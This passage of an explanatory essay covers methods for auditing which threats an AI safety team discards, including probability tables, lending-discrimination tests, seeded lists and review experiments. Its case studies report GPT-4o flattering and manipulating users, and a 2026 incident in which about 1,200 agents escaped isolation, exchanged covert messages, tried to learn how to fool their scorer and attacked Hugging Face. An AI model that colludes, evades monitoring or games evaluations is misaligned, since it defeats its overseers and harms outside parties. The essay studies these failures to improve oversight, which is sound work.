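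The team should also keep the original notes from the brainstorm, because a novel threat that somebody merged into a familiar one won't appear among the 40. Writing up the 32 rejections at five minutes each would take less than three hours. The record lists ways to cause harm, so the team has to protect it. An outside reviewer can do the first check without reading the record, using only the number of novel and familiar threats on the long and short lists.

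### How often luck leaves out every novel threat

Suppose the team drew its 8 threats at random. The first would be familiar with a probability of 30/40. If it was, the second would be familiar with a probability of 29/39, and so on down to the eighth:

30/40 × 29/39 × … × 23/33 = 0.076

A random draw would leave out all 10 novel threats about 7.6% of the time. If 20 teams each made such a draw, one or two would probably select no novel threats, so a single short list without any is weak evidence of bias. A reviewer should also ask how many selections the team has made, in case it is showing only the best or worst.

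Two empty short lists in a row are much harder to attribute to chance, with a probability of 0.076 × 0.076, or about 0.6%, if the two selections are independent. They are not independent if the team rejects the same threats in autumn that it rejected in spring, because it has then mostly repeated one decision.

A milder shortfall takes longer to detect:

| Number of selections | Chance that random draws keep no novel threats at all | Chance that they keep one or fewer per selection on average |
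|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 3% |

Researchers usually want this chance to be below 5%. A team that kept exactly one novel threat each time would need five selections, since four would leave the chance just above 5%. If the team reserves places for novel threats, it should count only the unreserved places.

### Bias or good judgement

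A tiny probability makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a reviewer can't use it or the survival ratio to tell whether the team was biased against novel threats or had good reason to discount them. To tell the difference, the reviewer needs to know how the threats turned out.

Researchers who study discrimination in lending have the same difficulty. They can compare how often a bank approves loans to two groups, or how often the borrowers in each group repay. A group that repays more often may have faced a stricter standard, since the bank seems to have accepted only its safest applicants. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, show that either comparison can mislead by itself. In their example, a bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and those from the other 64%, even though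 both faced the same standard, because the first group has more very safe applicants.

Gaebler and Goel prove that the two comparisons are reliable when they agree. If a group gets fewer loans and its borrowers also repay more often, the bank held it to a stricter standard. The proof relies on an assumption that holds, roughly, when the bank finds applicants from both groups equally hard to judge.

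A safety team could use the same method by treating a study that finds a real problem as a loan that the borrower repays. These invented figures cover five selections:

| | Familiar threats | Novel threats |
|---|---|---|
| On the long lists | 150 | 50 |
| Studied | 35 (23%) | 5 (10%) |
| Proved real, first case | 7 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| Proved real, second case | 7 (20%) | 0 |

In the first case, the team chose novel threats less often, and those it chose proved real more often. Both comparisons suggest that novel threats had to meet a stricter standard. In the second case, the two comparisons conflict, so the team may have been right to discount novelty. With only five novel threats, either result could be due to chance. Three or more of the ten real threats would fall among those five by chance about 9% of the time, and five threats that each had a 20% chance of being real would all prove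 false about a third of the time.

The assumption is doubtful here, because novel threats are probably harder to judge than familiar ones. This may matter less than it seems, because in Gaebler and Goel's example of a false accusation, the group that gets fewer loans is *easier* to judge. A more likely error is that the team's first attempt at a test misses a real problem. This would affect novel threats most and make the discount look more justified than it is.

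### Finding out about the rejected threats

The loan comparison uses only the threats that the team studied. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem, known as selective labels, in decisions about bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned for trial. The medical version is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a diagnostic test can seem more or less accurate than it is when only some patients get the definitive test.

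A team could avoid this problem by running short trials on a random sample of rejected threats, but it would need many trials. If 5% of the rejected novel threats are real and a two-day trial has a 60% chance of detecting a real one, the team would need 53 trials, or 106 days of work, for an 80% chance of finding at least one.

A team can also check its rejected threats with less work by waiting to see whether any come true. In conservation, *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed a 2009 search for little-known issues. Of the 15 topics on the short list, five had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. This suggests that the panel chose fairly well, but the review did not cover the topics the panel had rejected. According to *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* (2024), a later panel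 cut 96 topics to 15. Somebody could check the other 81 in 2035 if the panel keeps the list.

For AI, the comparison would be with reported incidents, and the result would depend on what counts as a match. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had described to US investors in official filings, sorting both into 24 types. For half of the 1,901 incidents with company filings both before and after, the company disclosed no risk of the incident's type at either time. The share without a match fell to 42% with seven broader types, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match.

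A safety team could get almost any answer it wanted by matching rejected threats to incidents loosely. If a threat about two systems learning to ignore each other is listed only as "monitoring systems fail", it could match dozens of unrelated incidents. The team should decide in advance that an incident must match the threat's steps as well as its damage, and the person who does the matching should not know which threats the team rejected.

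The filings cannot show what companies had thought of, because the law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media. Incident collections also have gaps. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which analyses 499 incidents, warns that they probably do not represent the range or frequency of real harms. Harm that builds up slowly, like missing details in hospital notes, might never be reported as an incident.

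### Seeding an old list

A faster test is to take a long list from a few years ago and add threats whose outcome is now known. The added threats should include some that later proved real and some that careful testing ruled out. Each group should include both threats that were novel when the list was written and threats that were already familiar. Raters then choose a short list without knowing which threats were added.

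The main measures are the shares of real and false seeds that the raters keep. Without the false seeds, a panel that kept everything strange would get a perfect score.

Raters could reject more of the real novel seeds than of the real familiar ones without being biased. If they have learned that most strange threats come to nothing, they will reject some real ones, and that may be sensible. To rule out this explanation, the organisers could tell raters that half of the novel seeds and half of the familiar ones are real. If raters still kept fewer real novel seeds than real familiar ones, but at least as many false novel seeds as false familiar ones, they would be worse at recognising novel threats. If they kept fewer novel seeds, both real and false, they would be applying a stricter standard to novel threats. But raters who have been told the proportions may choose more carefully than they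 do at work.

Good seeds are hard to find. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents in the AI Incident Database, although developers and researchers had given them relatively little space in their lists. But many of those harms were familiar, so the organisers would have to check whether each one already had precedents on the date of the list. They should also have one person rewrite every entry in the same style, because a description written after an incident tends to be clearer than a note from a brainstorm.

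Well-known cases make poor seeds because raters who work in AI safety will recognise them. It would be better to use raters from a neighbouring field, or seeds drawn from incidents that a company never made public.

### Assigning teams to procedures at random

Seeded lists can show how one procedure performs. To find out whether another procedure, such as reserving places for novel threats, would do better, organisers could give the same seeded list to many comparable teams and randomly assign each team a procedure. If teams chose their own procedures, those that already liked unusual ideas might all pick the same one.

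An experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, shows how much noise such a comparison would have to overcome. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how the 2021 organisers secretly sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of the 882 papers analysed, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

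On average, each committee accepted a little under a quarter of these papers, close to the rate of choosing 8 threats from 40. If safety teams were as inconsistent, a second panel would replace about four of the first panel's eight choices. The committees agreed even less on which papers raised ethical concerns, a judgement closer to spotting threats. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common.

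Comparing procedures takes many teams because the results are so noisy. If the number of novel threats on a short list varies as much between teams as between random draws, organisers would need about 20 teams per procedure for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one novel threat. They would need almost 80 per procedure to detect an average difference of half a threat. Few companies have that many safety teams, so several organisations would have to take part, or the organisers would have to recruit small panels of professionals for a day.

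Reserved places increase the number of novel threats by design, so counting those threats would also be an unfair way to judge the method. A better measure is how many real seeds of either kind the team keeps for the same number of days of planned work. The teams should not know that the study is about novelty, because they might then favour novel threats.

A single company can have two panels score the same list without seeing each other's results. It can then measure how inconsistent its selection is and reconsider any threat that only one panel kept. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it accepted most of those that only one committee had recommended, including 92 that it would otherwise have rejected.

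### An update that felt slightly off

A reviewer looking back at a failure should ask separately whether anyone foresaw it, whether anyone recorded it as a threat, and whether anyone rejected it, because hindsight makes it easy to assume that somebody ignored the right idea.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

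OpenAI's standard tests had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the measured results, and later called this the wrong decision.

People at OpenAI had clearly foreseen sycophancy in GPT-4o. They had discussed it for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But OpenAI did not require a test for it before release, and it had not brought its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, into the release process. OpenAI does not describe anyone considering such a test and rejecting it. A rejection record could have shown whether somebody rejected the test or nobody got round to it.

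The case is good evidence that a company can give too little weight to something it has not measured, but weak evidence about novel threats, because sycophancy was already a known problem. It also cannot show that OpenAI should usually trust its testers' unease. OpenAI would have had more reason to set that unease aside if testers had felt the same way about several earlier updates that caused no trouble, and it does not report how often that happened. It did promise to let such judgements block future releases, even when the measured results look good.

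### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to judge. Two employees of the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents involved behaved. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

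The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts, which METR lists as a weakness. More importantly for a retrospective check, they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of such an attack, written it down or rejected it.

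Other documents show that people had foreseen parts of the attack. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a capable model might escape its test environment, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discussed collusion between AI agents 17 months before the attack. Slattery and colleagues include a category for risks from several agents, with covert messages as an example. The threat therefore had a precedent on a public list by a loose standard, but a strict standard would require an entry about hundreds of separately tested agents organising themselves to attack another company. No public document shows that OpenAI had such an entry.

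There were also warnings before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

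That decision was a kind of rejection, but the staff were responding to something that had already happened, and a team shortening a brainstormed list has no such event to respond to. The case is stronger evidence that OpenAI did not pass on or act on what its staff had seen than that it had discarded a novel threat. OpenAI's technical report lists several risks its network controls were meant to address, such as unauthorised outside connections. It does not mention messages between agents, but the list may be incomplete.

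### The trouble with hindsight

All of these warnings are easier to recognise now. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 study, Fischhoff (2003) found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely, and changed their minds about which facts had mattered. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one successful repeat of this study, with 890 people, and two failures (*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*). It also lists a successful repeat of a related experiment, with 608 people and an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations (*On the psychology of experimental surprises*).

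Knowing the outcome can also make a decision look worse. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with 692 people, who rated the same decision lower when it had turned out badly. The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June may have made a poor decision, but the attack two weeks later is not enough to prove it.

Even an expert who knew about the attack could not work out what had happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five mistaken beliefs, including that only a few agents were involved, that they had barely communicated, and that they wanted to steal the answers. Cotra's surprise is a reason to doubt anyone who now calls the attack obvious, though it does not show that nobody at OpenAI saw it coming.

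A dated rejection record helps because nobody can rewrite it after the event. To check a dismissed warning, a reviewer could mix the alert that came before an incident with 30 others that led to nothing, remove the dates and outcomes, and ask security staff from another organisation which ones they would have acted on. If they picked the real warning no more often than the others, the decision to dismiss it was probably reasonable. This would work best if the staff had not read about the incident.

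Such a review also needs records of the false alarms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If a log contained only cases of misbehaviour, the reviewer would have no harmless alerts to mix in.
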